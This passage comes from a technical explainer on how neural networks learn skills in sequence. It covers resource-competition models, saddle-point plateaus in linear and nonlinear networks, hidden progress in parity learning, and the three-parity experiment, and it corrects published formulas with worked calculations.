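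At a frequency ratio of 100, $u_2 = 0.1^{0.01} = 0.977$ when the frequent skill completes, so the network has learned 2% of the rare skill. The frequent skill completes at time 0.92 and the rare skill at 1.90, a ratio of 2.1.

| Frequency ratio | Rare skill's level when the frequent one completes | Frequent skill completes | Rare skill's onset | Rare skill completes | Ratio of completion times | Ratio under gradient descent |
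|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 22 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.9 | 22 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 2.1 | 100 |

The conserved relation also accounts for the frequency ratio of about 22 found earlier. For the rare skill's onset to come after the frequent skill's completion, $u_2$ must still be at least 0.9 when $u_1$ reaches 0.1, which requires

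$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} \approx 22.$$

The required ratio depends on the thresholds for onset and completion. It would have to be about 7 with thresholds of 20% and 80%, and about 58 with 5% and 95%. With any reasonable thresholds, one skill must be several times as frequent as the other.

This doesn't fit the two-parity run well, where the frequency ratio was only ten. The model predicts a ratio of completion times of 1.7, fairly close to the observed two. But it also predicts that by the time the network finished the frequent parity, the rare one should have been about a fifth learned, with its squared loss down by 37%. In the run, the rare parity began to improve rapidly only afterward. Adjusting $\eta$ or $N_0$ can't fix this mismatch, because neither appears in the conserved relation. If this kind of competition affected the run, something else must have delayed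 the rare parity's start, such as the plateau that a parity has even when trained alone.

Waste adds $2.3N_0/p_i$ to the completion time of skill $i$ in the time formula, so it affects rare skills most. With relative frequencies of 1 and 0.01 and $N_0=0.01$, the frequent skill completes at 0.95 instead of 0.92, while the rare skill completes at 4.2 instead of 1.9. The rare skill's onset still comes after the frequent skill's completion, but its rise time increases from 0.8 to 3.0 and would be even longer if the skill were rarer. So a domino effect also requires $N_0$ to be small compared with the rare skill's frequency.

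### Gradient descent follows the same path

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, also obeys the conserved relation. On the loss $\sum_i p_iu_i^2$, its solution is $u_i = e^{-2p_it}$, so $u_2 = u_1^{p_2/p_1}$. When the network finishes learning the frequent skill, it has again learned 21% of a skill ten times rarer.

The reason is the same as for SignGD in the Geometry model. The Resource model divides all the rates of gradient flow by the same number, which changes the speed of training but not its path. Murray, Swenson and Kar (2017) proved in *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent* that gradient flow divided by the length of the gradient also follows the same path as ordinary gradient flow, but at constant speed.

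The difference is in the pace of learning. In the Resource model, the divisor shrinks along with the gradient, so the pace stays up when only the rare skill is left. The ratio of completion times is therefore 1.7 instead of 10 in one of the cases above, and 2.1 instead of 100 in the other.

The rare skill improves from the start, so it is somewhat misleading to say that it waits for the frequent skill to finish. It begins with 9% of the resources when the frequency ratio is 10, and with 1% when the ratio is 100. Its share reaches one half when the frequent skill is about 92% learned at a ratio of 10, and about 99% learned at a ratio of 100. This shift in resources is gradual, but it looks sudden at large ratios because it takes up so little of the run. At a ratio of 100, the rare skill's share rises from 10% to 90% in about an eighth of the time a skill takes to learn on its own.

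Competition changes how long the rare skill takes to learn. In the Resource model, removing the frequent skill makes the rare one complete at time 0.9 instead of 1.9, whereas under gradient flow removing it makes no difference. A plot of one skill's level against the other's can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter has to look at the times.

### The strict Domino model

The Domino model is the limit of the Resource model in which $N_0=0$ and each skill is vastly more frequent than the next, $p_1\gg p_2\gg p_3\gg\cdots$. At the start, $p_1u_1$ then makes up nearly the whole divisor, so

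$$\frac{du_1}{dt} \approx -\eta\,\frac{p_1u_1}{p_1u_1} = -\eta, \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} \approx 0 \quad (i>1).$$

The first skill rises in a straight line and finishes at $t_0=1/\eta$. Then $u_1=0$, the term $p_2u_2$ makes up nearly the whole divisor, and the second skill rises at the same speed. In general,

$$s_n = \begin{cases} 0 & t\le (n-1)t_0,\\ t/t_0-(n-1) & (n-1)t_0<t\le nt_0,\\ 1 & t>nt_0.\end{cases}$$

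(The formula printed by Liu and colleagues starts every skill one interval later, which doesn't fit their own derivation.)

The word "waiting" would be accurate here, because each skill stays at exactly zero until the previous one is complete. Each pair of neighboring skills also meets all three conditions for a domino effect. The gap between 90% of one skill and 10% of the next is $0.2t_0$, and each skill takes $0.8t_0$ to rise from 10% to 90%. The first two skills reach 90% at $0.9t_0$ and $1.9t_0$, which gives the limiting ratio of 2.1. The frequencies affect only the order in which skills are learned, so it is easy to calculate how long a network needs to learn many skills.

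A clean sequence requires a very strong assumption about the data. If each skill has to be at least 22 times as frequent as the next, the fifth skill is less than 1/230,000 as frequent as the first. With frequencies proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a factor of 22 requires $\alpha$ to be at least 4.5 between the first and second skills, 7.6 between the second and third, and 10.7 between the third and fourth. Even a very steep distribution therefore produces a clean sequence only among the first few skills.

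### How closely the Resource model matches the Geometry model

Liu and colleagues tested the conserved relation on the Geometry model by plotting $u_i^{1/p_i}$ for every skill. The curves should coincide if the relation holds, and they approximately did, except for very rare skills. This exception isn't surprising, because the plot magnifies small deviations in rare skills. For a skill with frequency 0.001, it raises $u_i$ to the power 1,000, which turns 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into 0.00004. But ordinary gradient descent would also pass this test, which checks only the path the skills follow. The speed at which they move along that path needs a separate check.

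In the previous section's calculation for SignGD with many random directions, the rare skill's speed was $p_2u_2/\sqrt{(p_1u_1)^2+(p_2u_2)^2}$. The Resource model replaces the divisor with the sum $p_1u_1+p_2u_2$. The paths are identical, but the Resource model is slower because the sum of two positive numbers is larger than the root of the sum of their squares. On the plot of $u_1$ against $u_2$, the SignGD time is the length of the curve, while the Resource time is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance.

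For two equally frequent skills, completion takes 1.80 units in the Resource model and 1.27 under SignGD, so the Resource model's time is about 40% longer. When one skill is 9 times as frequent as the other, the completion times are 1.13 and 1.90 in the Resource model and 0.94 and 1.64 under SignGD. When it is 99 times as frequent, they are 0.92 and 1.90 in the Resource model and 0.90 and 1.85 under SignGD. The Resource model is therefore most accurate when the frequencies are far apart, which is also where the domino effect occurs. The ratio between its two completion times is close to the SignGD ratio throughout, because both times are too long by similar factors.

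The regression theories have another divisor, the square root of the remaining error. In that setting, the variance of the data along a direction plays the role of frequency. With one example per step and no noise in the answers, their equations imply that the last remaining direction is learned at a speed proportional to the square root of its variance. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take ten times as long to learn, compared with a hundred times as long under gradient descent and the same time in the Resource model. It takes longer than in the Resource model because each example also varies along the other directions, which makes many of the signs wrong. The common divisor, and with it the common path, is therefore better supported than the exact form of the divisor.

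Even the common divisor depends on the skills pointing in random directions across many parameters. With the Hadamard rotation, the rare skill doesn't improve at all until the frequent one is nearly learned, and with one parameter per skill, both improve together. The conserved relation does not hold in either case.

### More skills than dimensions

Everything so far assumes perpendicular task vectors, which is impossible if there are more skills than parameters. Moving along one task vector then changes other skills too, for better or worse. Liu and colleagues extended the Resource model to this case with the inner products $C_{ik}=t_i\cdot t_k$ of the Geometry model's task vectors:

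$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\sum_k C_{ik}\,p_ku_k}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}.$$

Each $C_{ii}$ is 1. A positive $C_{ik}$ means learning skill $k$ also improves skill $i$, and a negative one means it makes skill $i$ worse. The task vectors determine these numbers, so the extension adds no parameters to fit.

Suppose, for example, that three task vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that $C_{ik}=-\tfrac12$ for every pair. The vectors add up to zero, so the three skill levels always do too, and no parameter setting can bring all of them to 1. Suppose also that the relative frequencies are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At the start, the numerator is 0.945 for the first skill, $-0.405$ for the second and $-0.54$ for the third, so the first improves and the other two get worse. The second skill falls to about $-0.25$. By then the first skill's gradient has shrunk enough for the second to recover,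 and it ends at 0.73. The first ends at 0.97 and the third at $-1.70$, far worse than before training.

The second skill's fall and recovery is an example of non-monotonic learning. A negative correlation with a more frequent skill is enough to cause it. When there are more skills than dimensions, such correlations are generally unavoidable, and some skills may never recover. Liu and colleagues ran the Geometry model with 10 parameters and between 5 and 100 skills, using SignGD. As the number of skills grew, some stayed unlearned or became worse than random guessing. The extended Resource model reproduced these curves well, including the reversals. It also did so with the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, after Liu and colleagues replaced $u_k$ with that loss's gradient, $e^{-s_k}/(1+e^{-s_k})$.

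This test is more demanding than the agreement on perpendicular skills because the reversals have to occur in the right places. It still compares one simplified model with another. In a real network, the experimenter isn't given the task vectors needed to calculate $C_{ik}$.

### The speed constant

Liu and colleagues set $\eta=2\sqrt n\,\delta$, where $n$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is the optimizer's step size. Their starting point is that one step of SignGD changes every parameter by $\delta$ and therefore covers a distance of $\sqrt n\,\delta$.

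The factor of 2 can't be right for a single skill. The skill level is the distance covered along a task vector of length one, and no step can move further along that vector than the step's total length, so the speed is at most $\sqrt n\,\delta$. The 2 may come from the derivative of the squared loss, but SignGD discards the size of the gradient.

For one random task vector $t$ the speed is easy to calculate directly. Every step moves parameter $j$ in the direction that improves the skill, so the skill level rises by

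$$\delta\sum_{j=1}^n|t_j|.$$

This sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, is also the measure that *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* uses for the progress SignGD can make from a given gradient. The entries of a random vector of length one behave like draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. Adding up $n$ of them gives

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\,\delta \approx 0.80\sqrt n\,\delta.$$

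The formula of Liu and colleagues underestimates the number of training steps by a factor of 2.5. With their 1,000 parameters and step size of 0.0003, it predicts that a skill trained alone takes 53 steps, but a direct calculation gives 132. Even with the most favorable task vector, whose entries are all of equal size, the skill would take 105 steps.

The speed still grows as $\sqrt n$ if the task vectors are spread over many parameters. Bernstein and colleagues measure this spread by a density, $\phi = \|v\|_1^2/(n\|v\|_2^2)$, which is 1 if all entries of a vector have the same size, $1/n$ if only one is nonzero, and $2/\pi\approx0.64$ for a random vector. The speed is then $\sqrt{n\phi}\,\delta$. They found that the gradient of an image network, ResNet-20, stayed dense throughout training. This is encouraging for the $\sqrt n$ rule, although the gradient of a single skill could be much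 sparser than the total gradient.

A wrong constant stretches the whole time axis but leaves all the ratios above unchanged. The error matters if one takes $\eta$ from the formula and then chooses $N_0$ to fit measured curves. If the frequencies add up to 1, slowing the start by the missing factor of 2.5 would require an $N_0$ of 1.5, which would slow the rare skills far more later on. Calculating $\eta$ from the task vectors first avoids mistaking this error for waste.

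## Plateaus and saddle points under gradient descent

In the Geometry and Resource models, every skill that gets any share of the update improves from the first step. But real networks often plateau, improve quickly and then plateau again, even under plain gradient descent. This happens because a network with two or more layers multiplies weights together. When two factors are both near zero, changing one barely changes their product, so the gradient is also near zero. A network whose weights all start near zero starts close to a saddle point, which is a point where the gradient is exactly zero but some direction still lowers the loss.

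### The two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, exactly solved the simple case of a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by a second, with nothing nonlinear in between. They assumed squared error and whitened inputs (uncorrelated features with equal variance), so everything the network can learn from the data is in the correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes, which are the counterparts of skills. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with some strength $\lambda$.

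Let $a$ be the strength with which the first layer passes on a mode's input pattern, and $b$ the strength with which the second layer turns it into the output pattern. The loss on the mode is $\tfrac12(\lambda-ab)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(\lambda-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(\lambda-ab).$$

At $a=b=0$ neither changes. Raising both together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it, so this point is a saddle. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal they stay equal, and their product $\theta=ab$ obeys, in suitable units of time,

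$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(\lambda-\theta).$$

(Here $\theta$ is a single number, not the list of all parameters.) The product grows exponentially at first and then levels off at $\lambda$. Starting from $\theta_0$, it reaches a fraction $q$ of its final level at

$$t = \frac1\lambda \ln\!\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\lambda-\theta_0}{\theta_0}\right).$$

In an example with two modes, $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=1$, both start at 0.0001. The first reaches 90% at $t=6.05$, and the second reaches 10% at $t=7.01$. The loss falls from 2.5 to about 0.5, plateaus, and then falls to zero. The second mode would still reach 10% at $t=7.01$ without the first, because neither mode appears in the other's equation. A staircase in the loss is therefore not evidence that learning one skill allows another to start improving.

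The second mode's rise time from 10% to 90% is 4.39 and the first's is 2.20, so rise time is inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as we would expect if the modes were learned on separate schedules. The non-interacting skills of Nam and colleagues follow the same S-shaped curve, and each skill's frequency determines how fast it is learned.

The modes are independent only if they start in perpendicular combinations of hidden units. Otherwise, the equations of Saxe and colleagues contain terms that push two modes apart when they use the same combination. In simulations from small random weights, which don't meet this condition exactly, the curves still followed the formula closely. The curves of a network with a tanh nonlinearity did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

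### Initial weight size

The initial size of the weights determines whether the two modes look sequential.

| Initial $\theta$ | First mode's onset | First mode completes | Second mode's onset | Second mode completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.57 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.55 | 3.75 | 2.40 | 6.79 |
| 0.0001 | 3.85 | 6.05 | 7.01 | 11.41 |
| 0.000001 | 6.16 | 8.35 | 11.62 | 16.01 |

With an initial size of 0.1, the second mode is already at 10% when training starts, and the two curves overlap for most of the run. The second mode's onset follows the first mode's completion only if the initial size is below about 0.0007. The rise times are the same in every row, so smaller initial weights lengthen only the plateaus.

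Training again stops resembling a domino effect when the initial weights are very small. At an initial size of 0.0001, the gap between the first mode's completion and the second's onset is 16% of the time the first mode took, and at 0.000001 it is 39%. As the initial size approaches zero, the gap approaches 100%, because a mode half as strong has a plateau twice as long. So the second mode seems to start promptly after the first only for a limited range of initial sizes, which depends on the ratio of the two strengths.

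### When learning one skill changes the signal for another

Under gradient descent, skills can affect each other through the residual, the difference between the correct answer and the network's current output. For example, suppose a diagonal linear network predicts $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where each $\beta$ is the product of two weights of its own. The inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, and the correct answer is $2x_1+x_2$.

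Each $\beta$ grows at a rate equal to its size times the correlation between its input and the residual. At the start, the residual is the whole target. Its correlation with $x_1$ is $2-0.5=1.5$, and its correlation with $x_2$ is $1-2\times0.5=0$, so $\beta_2$ does not grow at first. If both coefficients start at 0.0001, $\beta_1$ levels off near 1.5 at about $t=8$. The residual is then $0.5x_1+x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.75 with $x_2$, so $\beta_2$ grows and reaches 0.1 at about $t=16$.

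Here learning the first skill does allow the second to be learned, with plain gradient descent and no shared weights. But the second skill goes through its own plateau first, because $\beta_2$ is still tiny when the signal for that skill appears.

The removal test gives opposite results depending on what the experimenter removes. If the experimenter removes the first skill's part of the answer, leaving just $x_2$, the second coefficient reaches 0.1 at about $t=7$ instead of 16, which looks like competition. If the answer stays the same but the experimenter fixes $\beta_1$ at zero, the second coefficient never grows, which looks like dependence. Both results are correct, because the first skill's part of the answer hides the second skill's signal until the model learns that part. An experimenter who suspects this kind of coupling should run both versions.

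Learning the first skill can also slow the second. With a correlation of +0.5, the signal for $\beta_2$ starts at 2 and falls to 0.75 once the network has fitted $x_1$.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turned this picture into a procedure for predicting when each step happens. It applies to two-layer networks trained with squared error from very small initial weights. At any moment, each hidden neuron is either dormant, with weights near zero, or active.

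1. All neurons start dormant, so the residual is the whole target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns toward the direction in which its output correlates best with the residual. This correlation is the neuron's utility. The neurons do this independently, since their outputs are too small to change the residual.
3. A neuron's weights grow at a rate set by its utility, so the procedure keeps a running total of each neuron's utility. The first neuron whose total reaches a threshold becomes active. The threshold depends on the neuron's initial size.
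4. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss until they can reduce it no further. The loss drops, and occasionally a neuron returns to being dormant.
5. The active neurons' output determines a new residual, and the procedure returns to step 2. The remaining dormant neurons keep their directions and their totals.

Coupled and uncoupled steps differ in how much the second has accumulated when the first occurs. For uncoupled modes with $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=1$ and an initial size of 0.0001, the threshold is $\ln 10{,}000=9.2$. The first mode reaches it at $t=4.6$. The second is halfway to the threshold at that time, continues at the same rate and reaches it at $t=9.2$. (The exact curves reach half their final height at 4.95 and 9.21.) In the example with correlated inputs, the second coefficient has accumulated almost nothing when the first becomes active, so nearly all of the second's plateau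 comes afterward.

Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in the limit of vanishing initial weights and under a standard technical condition on the inputs. For fully connected linear networks, they offer a conjecture that fits their simulations, but a general proof is still open.

Their most interesting case for the domino effect is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of one repeating pattern and used neurons that square their input. They proved that a dormant neuron's utility has no local maxima except at the pattern's strongest frequency component, so almost every dormant neuron should turn toward that component. Once the network has learned that component, it disappears from the residual, and the remaining neurons turn toward the next strongest. In a simulation with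 numbers from 0 to 19 and three components of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the components in that order.

Learning the first component does release the second, since few neurons would settle on the second while the first was still in the residual. The analysis simplifies one step by letting a whole group of neurons become active together. It gives a lower bound on the waiting time that grows as the inverse cube of a component's strength, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times as long, all else equal. Plateaus in nonlinear networks can thus be far more sensitive to signal strength than those in linear networks, where the waiting time scales as $1/\lambda$.

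### From one saddle to the next

Similar staircases appear in many architectures. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces them to two general facts about layers made of interchangeable units. These units are neurons in fully connected layers, kernels in convolutional layers and heads in attention layers.

Training can stall at solutions inherited from narrower networks. If a narrow network is at its lowest loss, adding a unit with zero weights, or replacing one unit with two copies that share its output, leaves its function unchanged and its gradient at zero. The best solution for a one-unit network, however poor, is therefore also a stationary point for a hundred-unit network, and usually a saddle. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network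 can keep behaving like a narrow one as it moves between these points. Zhang and colleagues prove both results for networks of any depth.

Together they let a network move from a saddle where it acts as if it had one unit to a saddle where it acts as if it had two, and so on. Whether training takes this route depends on whether one unit, or one direction, outgrows the others. The paper identifies two ways this happens in two-layer networks.

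In linear networks the data separate the modes. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then by the time the strongest mode's weights reach size 1, the next mode's weights have only reached about $\varepsilon^{1-\lambda_2/\lambda_1}$. In the example above, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the strengths are 2 and 1, so the second mode's weights are at about 0.1 and their product is at 0.01. (According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a simplified version of Muon removes this one-at-a-time growth.)

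In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, such as attention without its usual softmax step, differences in the random initial weights make the units learn at different times. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt=v^2$, with the solution $v=1/(1/v_0-t)$. A unit that starts at 0.01 grows without bound as $t$ approaches 100, while one that starts at 0.005 has only reached 0.01 by then. A twofold difference in initial value is therefore enough for the first unit to finish learning before the second has visibly begun.

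This second mechanism can cause a network to learn equally strong skills one at a time. In simulations, giving all modes the same strength removed every plateau of the linear network except the first, but the attention network kept its plateaus. Adding attention heads shortened them, because the largest initial values lie closer together when there are more random draws. Widening the linear network made little difference. So when a network learns equally frequent skills one after another, the later skills don't necessarily build on the earlier ones.

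Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus of both networks, but plateaus can occur even when the weights don't start near zero. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights that nearly matched those of a narrower network. The loss fell at once and then went through plateaus.

Some networks don't follow this pattern of moving from saddle to saddle. While its weights are small, a tanh network behaves like a linear one and its units align. Tanh doesn't preserve that alignment as the weights grow, so nothing steers training toward the next saddle. A linear network with a single output needs only one hidden unit to reach its best fit, so it has no later saddles of this kind.

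### What is proved for deep nonlinear networks

Theorems about deep nonlinear networks cover only the first escape, when training leaves the saddle at zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study networks whose units output zero for negative inputs. They prove that along the best escape direction, a single direction dominates the weight matrices of the deeper layers, with the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times the others. This bound is only 2 at layer 16. They suggest that a sequence of saddles follows but don't prove it.

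Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove how long the first plateau lasts for smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, under gradient flow with squared error and one output. Suppose the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others with weights of ordinary size. The escape time is then proportional to

$$\frac1\Gamma \times \begin{cases} 1 & r=1,\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2,\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge3,\end{cases}$$

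where $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the target. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the escape time with two small layers, but multiplies it by about 10 with three and by about 100 with four. The total depth affects only the constant in front. In experiments on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula predicted escape times well after the authors had fitted the constant on a single case.

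Their second result limits how far saddles can explain sequential learning. When the target combines several nonlinear features and the network has one output, the network's overlaps with all the features grow together in fixed proportions as it escapes the first saddle. This is because the network is almost linear near zero, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to grow in. The theorem doesn't cover later training or networks with several outputs, so separate steps could still occur in those cases.

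It doesn't cover parity either, because it requires $\Gamma>0$. No single bit of a uniformly random string correlates with the parity of two or more bits, so $\Gamma=0$ for parity and a network must leave its plateau through weaker, higher-order signals.

Beyond the first escape, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their two mechanisms carry over to each layer of a deep network, and they show simulations of deep networks that learn in steps. No theorem establishes when a deep nonlinear network reaches its second saddle, or whether it comes near one. Nearly all the proofs also assume gradient flow, so they don't directly apply to Adam.

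### Progress that the loss doesn't show

A network can change in important ways during a plateau. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove this in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* for a large linear network with whitened inputs, where one layer starts at zero and the other at small, equal-sized, randomly oriented weights. First, the network's output directions turn toward those in the data while the loss stays at its initial value. This phase takes about the same time however small the initial weights are. The network then learns the strengths of the modes, strongest first, which takes longer when the initial weights are smaller. If $\rho$ sets the initial size, then by time $s\ln(1/\rho)$ the network has learned the modes stronger than $1/(2s)$, provided it has enough hidden units. With many modes of closely spaced strengths, the steps in the loss merge into a smooth decline.

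The hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found in sparse parity in 2022 is similar. They argued that from the start of training, the gradient on the relevant bits differs slightly from the gradient on the others, and that SGD steadily amplifies this difference rather than finding the right bits by random search.

A single quadratic neuron is enough to show how this works. Code the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, so that the parity of the first two bits is the product $x_1x_2$, and let the neuron output $c\,(w\cdot x)^2$ minus its average. Expanding the square gives a term for every pair of bits, and only the term $2c\,w_1w_2\,x_1x_2$ correlates with the answer. While the output is small, gradient flow therefore gives

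$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2w_1w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_1}{dt}=2c\,w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=2c\,w_1,$$

and the weights on the other bits stay almost where they are. If there are 50 bits and every weight starts at 0.01, then $c$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ all follow $dg/dt=2g^2$ and would shoot upward at $t=50$.

| Time | Growth of the two relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 51% |
| 25 | 2× | 54% |
| 33 | 3× | 58% |
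| 45 | 10× | 85% |
| 47.5 | 20× | 97% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only three percentage points because the 1,224 irrelevant pairs of bits together still outweigh the right one. The squared error changes even later. At 97% accuracy, it has fallen by only about 3%, since the output usually has the right sign but is still far too small. Judged by accuracy, the skill seems to start improving at around $t=40$, although the weights have been growing since $t=0$.

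(The example assumes that the initial signs of $c$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ match. A wide network has many neurons for which they do.)

### The two-parity run again

Liu and colleagues observed a ratio of two in their two-parity run with Adam, which competition in the Resource model roughly explains. That competition does not explain why the rare parity started late, but a plateau would. Whether plateaus can explain the whole result without competition depends on the optimizer.

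Separate schedules can't explain the observed ratio of two under gradient descent, since the rare parity would take ten times as long, but they might under Adam. If Adam ignored the size of the gradient, two parities on separate neurons would finish together. But a rare skill's gradient is also noisier if fewer examples in each batch belong to it. When noise dominates, Adam's progress depends on the ratio of signal to noise, which is proportional to the square root of the skill's frequency $p$, so a tenfold rarer parity would take about 3.2 times as long. The observed ratio lies between these extremes, so the two parities could have had separate schedules.

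Alternatively, plateaus and competition may act together. Until the network learns the frequent parity, examples of it add noise to the gradient of every shared weight, including weights on bits that only matter to the rare parity. Adam divides its updates by the size of this noise, so if the 0.1 is a weight in the loss, hidden progress on the rare parity runs at about a tenth of its full speed until the noise disappears.

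Suppose the frequent parity has a plateau of 800 steps and is complete at step 1,000. By then the rare parity has made 100 steps' worth of progress, so it is 700 steps from the end of its plateau and 900 from completion. The table compares this rough estimate with the alternatives.

| Explanation | Rare parity's onset | Rare parity completes | Completes when trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plateaus, gradient descent | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
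| Separate plateaus, Adam, moderate noise | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Competition without plateaus (Resource model) | 680 | 1,710 | 810 |
| Plateaus and competition | 1,700 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Observed by Liu and colleagues | after 1,000 | about 2,000 | – |

(The noise in the second row is chosen to give the observed ratio.) Separate plateaus under Adam and the combined explanation both fit the published description and are hard to distinguish from the learning curves alone, but the combined explanation seems more likely. In the experiment with two squares, when each skill had its own half of the network, the rare skill usually took about as long to learn as the frequent one, although it was absent from 99% of the examples. Its own noise evidently didn't slow it much. But that task differs from parity and lacks its long plateau, so the evidence is only indirect.

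The removal test would show which of these two explanations is right, because the rare parity, trained alone, should take twice as long to learn under one as under the other.

Measuring hidden progress in the same runs would be a second way to test whether the two parities compete or are learned on separate schedules. This requires recording the weights on the rare parity's relevant bits throughout the joint and solo runs. If the schedules are separate, these weights should grow from the start of the joint run, as they do in the solo run. If the parities compete, the weights should barely grow until the network has learned the frequent parity, then speed up sharply. The solo run is needed for comparison because such weights accelerate even without competition, as in the single-neuron example.

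## Skills that depend on earlier skills

Competition and plateaus can delay a skill that is unrelated to the one learned before it. A skill can also start late because the network builds it from earlier ones. Experiments on this dependence again use parities, because a parity of many bits is very hard to learn directly but much easier to build from smaller parities.

### Why long parities are hard

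If each bit is again $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of the first four bits is the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Take a neuron that outputs $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is some nonlinear function, and consider how hard the gradient pushes its weight on the fourth bit. Up to a constant, the push is the average over all inputs of

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4\cdot x_4\,\sigma'(w\cdot x) = x_1x_2x_3\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

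If we expand $\sigma'$ in powers of $w\cdot x$, only terms that contain $x_1x_2x_3$ have a nonzero average. The gradient with respect to $w_4$ is therefore proportional to $w_1w_2w_3$ while the weights are small.

In an untrained network with $d$ input bits, a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. For 32 bits that is 0.18, so the push on $w_4$ is proportional to $0.18^3$, or about 0.006. For a parity of two bits, the push on $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$ alone and is 32 times as strong.

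Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give the general rule for learning a parity of $k$ bits out of $d$. The signal at the start is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, and SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about $d^{k-1}$ steps to find all $k$ bits. The number of steps is the inverse square of the signal, as expected when the signal has to stand out from sampling noise. Ignoring constants, with 32 input bits a two-bit parity takes about 32 steps and a four-bit parity about 33,000, while a parity of 16 bits out of 64 takes about $10^{27}$.

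Once $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ have grown to ordinary size, the push on $w_4$ is no longer weak, so finding some of the relevant bits early makes the rest easier to find. In a network with several hidden layers, an early layer can also simplify the problem by computing $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$. The four-bit parity is then the product of those two numbers, which is a two-bit parity.

### The three-parity experiment

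Liu and colleagues tested whether networks benefit from this. They gave a network strings of 32 bits and asked for three answers at once,

$$y_1 = x_1\oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_3\oplus x_4, \qquad y_3 = x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3\oplus x_4,$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits and keeps only whether the total is odd. The third answer is $y_1\oplus y_2$. The network had 50 hidden neurons, and they trained it with Adam on a fixed set of 10,000 examples, using all of them at every step. It began to improve on $y_3$ right after it reached perfect accuracy on $y_1$ and $y_2$.

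All three tasks had the same frequency, so rarity can't explain the delay, but competition still might. A four-bit parity starts with a much weaker gradient than a two-bit one, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ could have dominated the shared updates until the network learned them, just as more frequent skills would.

To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with $x_5\oplus x_6\oplus x_7\oplus x_8$. Like $y_3$, this task is a four-bit parity with the same frequency and competes with the same two tasks, but it shares no bits with them. The network learned it much later than $y_3$, so difficulty and competition are not enough to explain the timing.

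The control shows that learning $y_1$ and $y_2$, or the bits they depend on, must have helped the network learn $y_3$, so difficulty alone can't explain why $y_3$ came later. The two easier tasks were present in both runs, so competition from them may still have delayed both versions of the third task. Measuring that delay would take a third run with the four-bit parity alone.

The control also doesn't show what the network reused. In a network with one hidden layer, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are first computed at the output, so no later neuron can take them as input. The network more likely reused hidden neurons that already had large weights on the first four bits. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the network used the earlier tasks "at least in some implicit way."

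A different choice of tasks could distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose the first two answers were $x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3$ and $x_2\oplus x_3\oplus x_4$. Together they involve the same four bits, but knowing both answers gives no information about the parity of all four. If the network still started improving on $y_3$ soon after learning them, finding the right bits would be enough.

### Staircases and leaps

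The easier steps can also be part of a single task. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of 30 bits. One was the product of ten bits, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. The other was the staircase

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \cdots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10},$$

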